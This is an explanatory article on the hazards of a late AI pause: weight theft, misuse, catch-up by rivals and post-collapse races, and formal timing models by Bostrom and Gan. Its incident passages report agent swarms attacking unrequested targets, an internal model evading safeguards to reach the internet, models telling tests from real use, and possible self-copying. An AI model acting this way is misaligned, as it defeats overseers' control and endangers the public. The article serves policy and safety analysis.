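# Risks of holding already-dangerous AI models through a late pause

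## What a pause stops and what it leaves in place

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) development is a halt to building more capable systems. A company may adopt one on its own, a government may require one by law, or several states may agree on one by treaty. Public calls for a pause go back at least to 2023. Supporters mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to make stronger systems safe and governments time to decide what to permit.

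A pause stops developers from training new models, but by itself it does nothing about the models they have already trained. This matters little unless some of those models can do great harm, in which case somebody has to guard them for as long as the pause lasts, while developers outside the pause may be building equally dangerous ones. The later a pause begins, the more likely it is that dangerous models will already exist when it starts.

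### Why a costly model is easy to copy

The systems at issue are large neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a question into an output through an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern those steps. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The longest stage, pretraining, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

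Post-training comes afterwards and costs much less. In this stage, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse certain requests. A later owner can use the same methods to add abilities or remove the refusals.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, doesn't require repeating the training, and one running copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that training took. It does require the model's weights, which are stored in an ordinary file. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in current systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The owner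 still has the original after a theft, so nobody would notice a missing file.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once copies have spread, and users can run them without monitoring. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Most of these protections run on the developer's servers, so they would be missing from a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

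### Four things a pause can cover

People who argue about "a pause" often have different kinds of halt in mind. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was an early attempt to separate them. It describes what developers should do when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict outside access to similar models already in service, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same once they heard of the failure. Alaga and Schuett pointed out that restricting access is impossible where the weights are already public.

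Their list has no separate entry for a developer's own use of its models, which mattered less in 2023 but matters a good deal now. By June 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude had written over 80 percent of the code merged into internal repositories as of May, according to a company figure relayed by Fudan University, up from single digits before early 2025. So a model can speed up the development of its successor even if no customer uses it. Four forms of pause are worth distinguishing, and a government or company can combine them.

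| Pause on | What stops | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs that would produce stronger models | Existing weights, public and internal use of them, research into cheaper methods |
| Research | Work on better algorithms, or its publication | Existing weights and their use, larger runs with known methods |
| Public deployment | Release of a model, or outsiders' access to it | The weights on the developer's servers, internal use, training of successors |
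| Use inside the developer | Staff and automated agents running the model for their own work | The weights, models already on sale, training and research by people |

Even combined, the four forms of pause in the table would leave the model weights on servers. Removing them would take a further decision to delete them or hand them to someone else. Much post-training could also continue under a rule that caps only the size of new training runs, although Alaga and Schuett count post-training as training.

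The most common simple proposal is a training-only moratorium, which forbids training stronger models but lets people keep using existing ones. Its weakness is that research can continue to reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a long international halt, use an estimate that this amount has fallen about threefold each year. They would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. If the trend held, a run at that limit three years later would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. A single invention can bring a larger gain than a typical year of research. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore restricts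 research as well as training, while leaving existing AI in use.

In November 2026, Anthropic combined three of the four forms on a small scale. It delayed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It also stopped general release of new frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, until its filters against misuse improve. And it set a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model in research on later ones. Customers noticed little, since the training delay did not change the availability of current Claude models, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said the company would spend part of the time on better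 protection for the coming model's weights, which suggests he thought the existing protection was not good enough for it.

### Where an early pause becomes a late one

Here, a pause is early if it begins before any existing model can cause catastrophic harm when someone runs it. Such harm would include helping a small group make a new biological weapon or disabling essential services across a country with a cyberattack. A pause is late if models with such abilities already exist or are about to. The distinction depends on what models can do rather than on the date, so a pause in 2026 could be late, and one in 2027 could be early if capabilities level off.

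Scher and colleagues write that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise governments would have to control inference (the running of models) as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Under an early pause, a data centre inspector only has to confirm that the chips are doing an approved kind of work and are not training anything large. Under a late pause, the inspector also has to find out which model is running, for whom and for what purpose. Inspections would also have to cover much smaller sites, since running a model takes fewer chips than training one.

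They also count a model as dangerous if it can do a substantial part of AI research, even if it cannot directly hurt anyone, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so undo the limits on hardware. Models may meet this second test before the first. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, though in its securities filing it based this on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress.

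Knowing where the line lies is much harder than defining it. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 essay on enforceable pauses, describes several ways to set the limit, including a freeze at the current frontier, a threshold of dangerous capability, and a cap on the number of chips one party may hold. A freeze or a chip cap is probably easier to check, but neither necessarily tracks danger, and the models that exist when the pause begins could fall on either side of the line. A capability threshold addresses danger directly but depends on tests that are not very good. Alaga and Schuett called setting this threshold one of the most difficult parts of their scheme, since a low threshold triggers costly halts over harmless models and a high one lets dangerous models pass.

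The tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task is clearly capable of it, but a model that fails may also be capable if the testers prompted it badly, gave it too little time or left out a tool it needed. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Even a correct result can go out of date, because post-training or better tools can make the same weights more capable. A government could therefore call a pause that it believes is early and learn a year later that it was late.

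A model on its developer's servers runs with filters and monitoring, most of which a stolen copy lacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place, which is true of a model they still control. But for deciding whether a pause is early or late, it is more useful to test what the weights could do in the hands of someone who had removed the safeguards.

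The strongest models of December 2026 are at least close to being dangerous. They work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with software tools and little supervision, singly or in large groups, and Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. Earlier in the year, in an incident involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was slight, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months of September a swarm with similar faults could hijack enough machines to take over the internet with a persistent network. This is one executive's forecast, and no test has confirmed it. The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than the public can use. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations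 because of its hacking ability. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report that some staff at both companies worry about unreleased models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. If Amodei's forecast is roughly right, a pause that began today would be late.

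### The hazards that remain, and what to compare them with

A late pause leaves four hazards in place. Outsiders may steal a dangerous model's weights, or an insider may leak them. Weights that a developer has already published stay in circulation, and users can keep modifying them. Customers may misuse models that remain in service by getting past the safeguards or finding harmful uses that the safeguards do not cover. Finally, states, companies or groups that the pause does not bind may build models as capable as the ones it was meant to contain.

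Two sources from late 2025 give rough estimates of the size of these problems. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of scientists, estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It also found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They thought an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years.

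Most of these hazards exist without any pause, so a late pause should be compared with no pause as well as with an early one. Under an early pause, the strongest existing models cannot cause a catastrophe, and a theft or leak would do limited damage. However, everyone starts forgoing the benefits of stronger systems sooner, and researchers have only weaker models to study. Those who don't join the pause are still a problem, although they start further from building dangerous models.

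The other comparison is with no pause at all. Developers then keep training, and each new generation of models gives thieves more powerful weights to steal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He wants companies to slow down instead. His "pacing" explicitly allows training to continue, so it counts as no pause here, although a strict enough version would be hard to distinguish from a series of short late pauses.

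In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says he thinks something like that series is most reasonable. He warns against picturing restraint as one long halt after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer checks that apply again at each new level of capability, with a real possibility of approval to continue. Under such a regime, the question of whether to pause early or late comes up at every stage, and the developer has a stronger model to guard each time it stops.

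Evidence that a dangerous model is easy to steal is a reason to stop before anyone builds it. That evidence is much less useful for deciding whether to stop once the model exists, because continuing leaves that model just as exposed and adds stronger ones. To show that a late pause is worse than no pause, a critic has to identify a hazard that the pause itself increases. For example, a pause might give rivals time to catch up or keep a stolen model valuable for longer.

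## Arguments that a late pause is less safe than an early one, and the replies

No government or company has yet held a long pause at any stage, so the arguments for pausing early or late rest mostly on reasoning, which can show which factors matter but not how much. Which is safer also depends on who is pausing, since a company acting alone has far less time than the United States and China acting together, and some of the disagreement comes from people picturing different pauses.

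### Stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set low limits now, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and a government that waits for a clear sign may act too late. A pause would then have to control inference as well as training, which is harder. They think delay also makes training itself harder to control, because chips spread to more owners, and governments that come to see superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) as a strategic prize may build secret data centres. In late 2025 they thought large secret data centres probably did not exist yet.

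Whether a late pause is harder to enforce than an early one, and by how much, depends on how well the company holding the dangerous model protects its weights and how far behind other developers are. If one company has the only copy and switches it off, the government has to guard only a few servers, which is a much smaller task than checking every data centre that could run the model. It needs those wider controls if a copy escapes or somebody else trains a comparable model.

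Some planners would accept those controls anyway. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while people go on using very capable models under monitoring. One commenter on the scenario wanted a complete ban on new models but would have let widely used ones keep running, because they probably won't contribute to a loss of human control. That may be right about loss of control, but it leaves out deliberate misuse.

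The argument for stopping early still applies after the first dangerous model has been built. If a government stops development after a model can disable a power grid but before one can also design a new pathogen, thieves cannot steal the more dangerous model. Having missed the first threshold, however, the government now has to control inference as well.

### Weights that improve after a theft

Some supporters of a pause argued in 2023 that the safe stopping point comes earlier than tests suggest. They reasoned that nobody can recall a stolen model once copies are widely available, and that later owners can make the weights more capable with better post-training and tools. If both are true, the harm from a theft depends on what people will be able to do with the weights years later, which the developer can't measure when it trains the model. Even a model slightly beyond the current frontier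 would then add some risk, whatever its test results. They also thought that security at AI companies was inadequate and might take years to improve.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true up to a point, but a given set of weights presumably has some limit to what it can do, and nobody knows where that limit is. In practice, the argument is a reason to leave a safety margin. A pause is early only if the strongest existing model would still not be catastrophically dangerous after other people had spent several years improving it.

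People holding stolen copies of a model would keep improving them with or without a pause, but a pause that restricted only training could make this worse. Researchers barred from training larger models would probably put more effort into getting more out of existing ones, and thieves could use any methods they published. Restricting that research as well would reduce the problem but make the pause more intrusive.

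### Whether anyone can stop in time

People who want to wait often have in mind a halt at the last safe moment. *Stop AI Now*, a newsletter essay by a former student of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, says this would require that somebody know where the danger begins, that governments stop development before it gets there, and that nobody disable the means of stopping in the meantime. If each condition had an illustrative 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold about half the time. The essay is pessimistic about every one of them. Development would also continue while the United States decided what to do, negotiated with China and persuaded everyone else to join.

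The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 are some evidence on the other side, because they showed that an alarmed government can act quickly. But they cut off access to finished models and did not stop training or involve China. A quick domestic halt might still allow time for a treaty, because the United States could threaten to resume if China refused to negotiate.

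Political support for a pause could grow or shrink as models improve. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a 2026 essay, defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. It argues that such systems would be worth so much money that their owners would fight a pause hard. But it concedes that mass unemployment might turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh the lobbying, and that AI may already be at human level by the time politicians are ready to act. In that case, the choice would be between a late pause and none.

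Another argument in the same essay applies particularly to late pauses. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research into stronger AI, and it will probably be better at the second because progress there is easier to measure. One person with a good model might then be able to do work that once took a team of specialists, and inspectors would have far more trouble finding that person than a laboratory.

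In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the AI 2040 plan answers a similar worry. The defender argues that a secret project would struggle to stay hidden and could hardly use the permitted expert-level models for AI research without the monitors noticing. The defender adds that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal.

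Monitoring works against people who rent a model from a cooperating company, but not against a group that runs a stolen or published copy on its own chips. The shortage of computing power affects that group too, but it would not last. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a thirtyfold shortage would disappear in about three years. Restrictions on research would lengthen that period, and help from capable AI would shorten it.

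### What happens if a late pause collapses

A pause can also fail openly, when a government withdraws or a developer breaks the rules. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that such a failure would be especially dangerous near the threshold of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI 2040 plan stops software progress just short of that threshold but lets companies keep building chips. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040.

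The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If a deal collapsed in 2033, after a hundredfold increase, the explosion that followed would be about 25 times as fast as the one the deal prevented. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year might take a day. Forethought adds that more companies and countries would by then have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would be tempted to start first for fear that the others would.

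A pause that allows chip production creates a hazard of its own, because computing power builds up while it lasts. This would happen in an early pause too, but whoever broke an early pause would still have to do the missing research, which would give other countries some time to react. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips instead and letting software advance slowly. It also points out that the added danger depends on what would have happened without the pause. A faster intelligence explosion makes little difference if one was coming anyway and was almost certain to kill everyone, but the pause makes things much worse if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether.

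### What a stronger model is good for

The main argument for waiting is that a month of pause may improve safety more if it comes later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects the largest safety gains once developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all intellectual work, but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test that system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom uses a timing model to turn this idea into recommended pause lengths. The argument also holds only if the total time available for pausing is limited, since otherwise governments could pause now for as long as they needed.

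Scher and colleagues doubt that the help would be good enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Early AGI might be too weak to solve it quickly. A stronger system might succeed, but building one means accepting more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. People would also need either to trust the system or to get useful work out of it without trusting it. Scher and colleagues allow that the plan might work if companies became far more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

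Safety research during a late pause also creates a security risk. Researchers need access to the dangerous model, and some of the most informative experiments require its weights. Each additional institute with a copy is another place the weights could leak from. The pauses that produce the most safety research would therefore probably be among the hardest to keep secure.

Defenders could benefit too, for example by using a strong model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to use and very hard to defend against. They add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins. For example, they think defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but only after a period in which AI can already attack them.

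This reply is stronger for biology than for computer security, where a late pause could help during the period that Scher and colleagues worry about. If one company has the model, gives only defenders access to it and trains nothing stronger, the defenders have time to fix vulnerabilities. They keep that advantage until someone steals the weights or a rival builds an equally capable model.

### Spending a lead

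A company acting alone does face a limit on how long it can pause, because it can stop only while it stays ahead of its rivals. If safety work is more productive near the threshold, the company should save its lead until then. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much time they make available. Strong international cooperation might give ten years and action by the American government one to three, while a leading company might have two to nine months of lead to use.

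A company that pauses late and unilaterally may not have enough time to make its model safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a company with a lead of one to twelve months and says that using the lead for safety work does not ensure a high degree of safety. If the research fails, the company still has a dangerous model and a rival now has one too, so there are two sets of weights to steal.

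A company might also not use its lead to pause when the time came. It would have to accept a certain and immediate loss to avoid a danger that is a matter of judgement, and the people making that judgement have a great deal of money at stake. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company said it expected that it would also slow down or pause if others verifiably did so.

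None of this is a reason to delay an international pause. Countries that pause together do not lose their lead over one another, so starting early uses up less of their lead than it would for a company pausing alone. They may still be politically willing to sustain a pause for only a limited time.

### Needless pauses and conditional ones

Another argument for waiting, made by Bostrom, is that if governments pause too early and nothing bad happens, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Advocates of an immediate pause expect a first pause to make later ones easier, because it would create inspectors, procedures and a precedent, and would show a public that feels powerless that governments can control the technology. Both sides can point to the Covid-19 pandemic, so the analogy does little to settle the disagreement. The pandemic left behind practical knowledge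 about vaccines and, in many places, hostility to lockdowns.

A conditional pause tries to avoid the problem by making the halt depend on evidence. Developers agree in advance to stop if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability in standard tests, and to continue only after showing that they can control the risk. Supporters argued in 2023 that more people would accept this than an unconditional halt, since nobody would have to give up anything until a test showed dangerous ability. They also argued that researchers would have better models to study, and that clear evidence of danger might persuade governments to hold the pause for longer.

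Testers can examine a model's abilities only once the model at least partly exists. If a pause begins only when a test finds dangerous abilities, the dangerous weights are already on a server, so the pause is late by design. An early pause requires a threshold well below the dangerous level. The gap must cover the improvement between one test and the next, any abilities the testers failed to find, and any that later owners could add through post-training. A threshold that low would sometimes stop harmless models, which would revive the complaint about needless pauses.

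An inspector can check a limit on training computation before the run starts, and so before a dangerous model exists. However, computation is a cruder measure of danger than tests of the model's abilities. Frequent tests during training would be a compromise, since the developer could stop partway through, but they help only if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for a test to catch them.

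### Longer exposure to the AI that exists

Bostrom writes that a pause can also backfire by prolonging the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI and to dangers unrelated to AI, when more advanced AI might have helped reduce both. The argument holds only if existing dangers continue during the pause and the next generation of models would lower the total danger.

Suppose existing dangers cause an expected harm of *h* per month, and continued development would change this to *g*, including any new dangers from the stronger models. A pause of *m* months then changes expected harm by *m* × (*h* − *g*). The pause increases harm if *g* is smaller than *h*, and prevents harm if the stronger models would add more danger than they removed, making *g* larger than *h*.

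Bostrom makes this point about pauses in general, and the part about other dangers does apply to all of them, since disease kills as many people in a month of early pause as in a month of late pause. But the harm from existing AI depends on when the pause starts. An early pause, by definition, starts before any model can cause a catastrophe, so existing AI does limited harm each month, while in a late pause the monthly harm may be large. Exposure to existing AI is therefore mainly an argument against late pauses, and a stronger one the longer they last.

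Continuing would be better only if *g* were smaller than *h*, and critics of the argument see no reason to expect more advanced AI to remove more danger than it adds while nobody knows how to control it. Bostrom thinks the world may become more dangerous as AGI approaches, through new biological weapons, swarms of drones or a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep a late pause fairly short, but he still favours a brief one in many cases.

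The design of the pause also affects the monthly harm, *h*. The developer can reduce it without needing a stronger AI by taking its most dangerous model out of service or giving only defenders access. This works only while the developer controls the weights, so the argument about exposure is strongest for weights that have been stolen or published.

### Which hazards the pause adds

The table distinguishes the hazards of having dangerous models at all from those that a pause creates or increases. It covers the case in which some developers remain outside the pause.

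| Hazard | No pause | Late pause | Early pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of dangerous weights | Present, with stronger models added over time | Present for models that exist at the start | Absent until an outsider trains such a model |
| Misuse of models in service | Present and changing with each release | Present unless the pause restricts use | Present, but short of catastrophe |
| Improvement of copies in circulation | Present | Present, perhaps faster if researchers turn to old models | Present, from a weaker starting point |
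| Rivals catching up with the leader | Slower, since the leader keeps moving | Faster, with a short distance left to danger | Faster, with a longer distance left |
| Sudden race after a collapse | Does not arise, though a race may already be under way | Severe, especially if chips have accumulated | Less sudden, since research is missing |

Only the risks in the last two rows, and possibly the third, are worse under a late pause than if development continued. All of these risks depend on the terms of the pause. Wider membership leaves fewer rivals outside, limits on chips slow a later race, and limits on research slow the improvement of old models. To reject late pauses altogether, a critic has to argue that governments could not agree on such terms or could not enforce them.

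### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of these disputes are about facts, such as how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, whether strong models help safety research more than they help a secret competitor, and whether one pause makes another easier. Better tests or more experience could in principle settle them. Many of the arguments also depend on whether developers can keep weights secret. If they can, a late pause needs fewer controls on inference, anyone doing research in secret has to work with weaker models, and defenders keep their advantage for longer. Otherwise, the case for stopping early becomes much stronger.

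Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, of whom about 170,000 die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. On that basis, a long delay could mean many more deaths, and a substantial risk can be worth taking to avoid it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and would wait decades if necessary. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing, while a delay would harm them comparatively little.

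People also differ over how much surveillance they would accept. A late pause probably requires more of it, because it has to cover inference. Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. A person who shares both fears has a reason to prefer an early pause, which can achieve more with inspections that are less intrusive.

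## Models of when to pause and how long to hold

Formal models of pause timing weigh the safety that researchers gain by waiting against the losses from waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In that model, the best time to launch AGI is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background danger. Bostrom's 2026 paper keeps this balance but divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a chosen delay afterwards, so it can compare early pauses with late ones.

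### From a single decision to a launch date

Bostrom counts only people now alive and measures their interests in years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, so about one in 40 dies each year. A successful launch would cut mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

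He then lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. Let *P* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone and *k* the proportional rate at which research is reducing it. Another short wait is worthwhile roughly as long as

*k* × *P* > (1/40) × (1 − *P*).

The left side is the fall in risk that a year of waiting brings. The right side is the chance that a given person dies during that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. (One entry in Bostrom's published table is wrong, as a reader who rebuilt the model noticed: for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, it gives 14.3 years where his formula gives 31.4.)

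The last step in Bostrom's model makes the speed of safety research depend on the stage of development. The time until launch is now the time until AGI is available (Phase 1) plus a deliberate delay (Phase 2). In Phase 1, researchers work on weaker systems and reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. In Phase 2, they can work on the AGI itself, and Bostrom assumes that progress is fast at first and then slows.

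| Stage after AGI is available | Length | Fall in risk per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | Researchers can examine and alter the actual system for the first time |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI tools help |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | The benefit of having the system roughly offsets the shortage of tractable problems |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Only fundamental research remains |

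These rates are judgements that Bostrom offers to show a pattern. This version also gives less weight to years of life far in the future and to each additional year in a very long life.

### Why short late pauses come out best

The result depends heavily on these rates. Stage 2a removes 30 percent of the risk in under four months, and stages 2a and 2b together remove 48 percent in 1.3 years. At the Phase 1 rate of 5 percent a year, a 48 percent reduction would take almost 13 years. Anyone who accepts these rates and thinks waiting has downsides will prefer to wait late rather than early.

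If AGI were available today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These pauses end exactly when stages 2a, 2b and 2c end, because waiting stops being worthwhile when progress slows. The pause lengths therefore mostly reflect how long each stage is assumed to last, and assuming a fast stage of three years would give a longer pause.

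Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. For a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. This result goes further than favoring late pauses, because it would make an early pause a mistake even if governments could sustain both an early and a late one.

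In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it periodically. They launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. If AGI were available today, they would wait an average of 1.4 years for a system whose true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years for one whose risk is 99 percent. So developers would have to guard the most dangerous systems longest.

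### When waiting becomes more dangerous

Bostrom doubles the annual death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 once AGI is available, to represent the extra danger he fears as AGI approaches. The table compares the best pauses in two of his eight scenarios, both with progress of 5 percent a year in stage 2c.

| Starting risk | AGI today, usual mortality | AGI today, doubled mortality | AGI in 5 years, usual mortality | AGI in 5 years, doubled mortality |
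|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest. It is small for pauses that already end with the burst of fast progress, but it cuts several of the longer ones by more than half. A fall in mortality before launch lengthens the pauses. If mortality dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year, the 6.3-year pause for a starting risk of 80 percent would become 18 years.

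### Objections to counting only people now alive

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent. In reply to similar complaints online, he said that the view he examined may be part of a more plausible one and that studying it separately is useful. Bostrom's paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

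The length of the pause depends heavily on the premise. One commenter reran the simple model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk of catastrophe at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. Other commenters complained that Bostrom assigns no probability to ordinary medical research extending life, which would also reduce what people lose by waiting.

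None of this directly challenges the assumption that safety research speeds up once the real system exists. Someone who cares about future generations could accept it and still favour a late pause, though a much longer one. But a longer pause also means that somebody has to contain the system for longer.

### Adding the chance of escape

Phase 2 of Bostrom's model contains no chance that the finished system gets out before its developer chooses to launch it. Suppose that in each year there is a probability *p* that somebody steals or leaks the weights, or that the model copies itself elsewhere. The weights stay in custody for one year with probability 1 − *p* and for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

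1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

If *p* is 5 percent, the chance of an escape is 5 percent after one year, 23 percent after five and 40 percent after ten. The 5 percent figure is illustrative and not based on any measurement. The table also shows a lower and a higher value of *p*, and includes the three pause lengths that recur in Bostrom's results.

| Length of pause | *p* = 1% a year | *p* = 5% a year | *p* = 20% a year |
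|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 year | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1.3 years | 1.3% | 6% | 25% |
| 5 years | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 6.3 years | 6% | 28% | 75% |
| 10 years | 10% | 40% | 89% |

The formula treats *p* as constant and each year as independent of the others. If the developer improved its security during the pause and halved *p* each year from 5 percent, the total risk would level off just under 10 percent, however long the pause lasted. Sharing the model raises the total risk. If three institutes each held a copy for five years, each with an independent 5 percent annual risk of losing it, the chance of at least one loss would be 54 percent.

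An escape matters for timing only to the extent that it does harm. If *d* is the chance that an escape kills everyone, the condition for waiting becomes approximately

*k* × *P* > (1/40 + *p* × *d*) × (1 − *P*).

With *p* at 5 percent and *d* at one half, the new term adds 2.5 percentage points a year, the same amount Bostrom adds when he doubles mortality. His results for doubled mortality therefore also show roughly how an extremely dangerous model that is prone to escape would change the best pause. If only one escape in a hundred killed everyone, the term would add 0.05 points a year and change almost nothing.

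That insensitivity comes partly from measuring harm in average years of life. An escape that killed a million people would barely change that average, since a million is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, but no government would consider those deaths negligible. The 11-year pause also carries a 43 percent chance of an escape at *p* = 5 percent, unless security improves during the pause.

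### A model that includes the danger of standing still

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes a danger from the AI model that a developer holds during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes most of his scenario's main numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, a leading developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, there is a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI on the way.

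The danger has two sources. Having a model of a given ability in the world adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in ability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. If the developer later resumes exactly where it stopped, the value of pausing for one more month is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the proportion of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of the model in hand. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*).

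At the start of the 18 months, *A* is large and *w* is tiny, so a month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as the current model becomes more dangerous and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. That date moves to month 16.7 if the developer gives its research chips to safety work, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its chips to customers. Pauses are therefore harmful only in the last few months, but capability also rises fastest then. The second half of the capability gain takes only about three months, so a government that meant to stop at the last useful moment could easily miss it.

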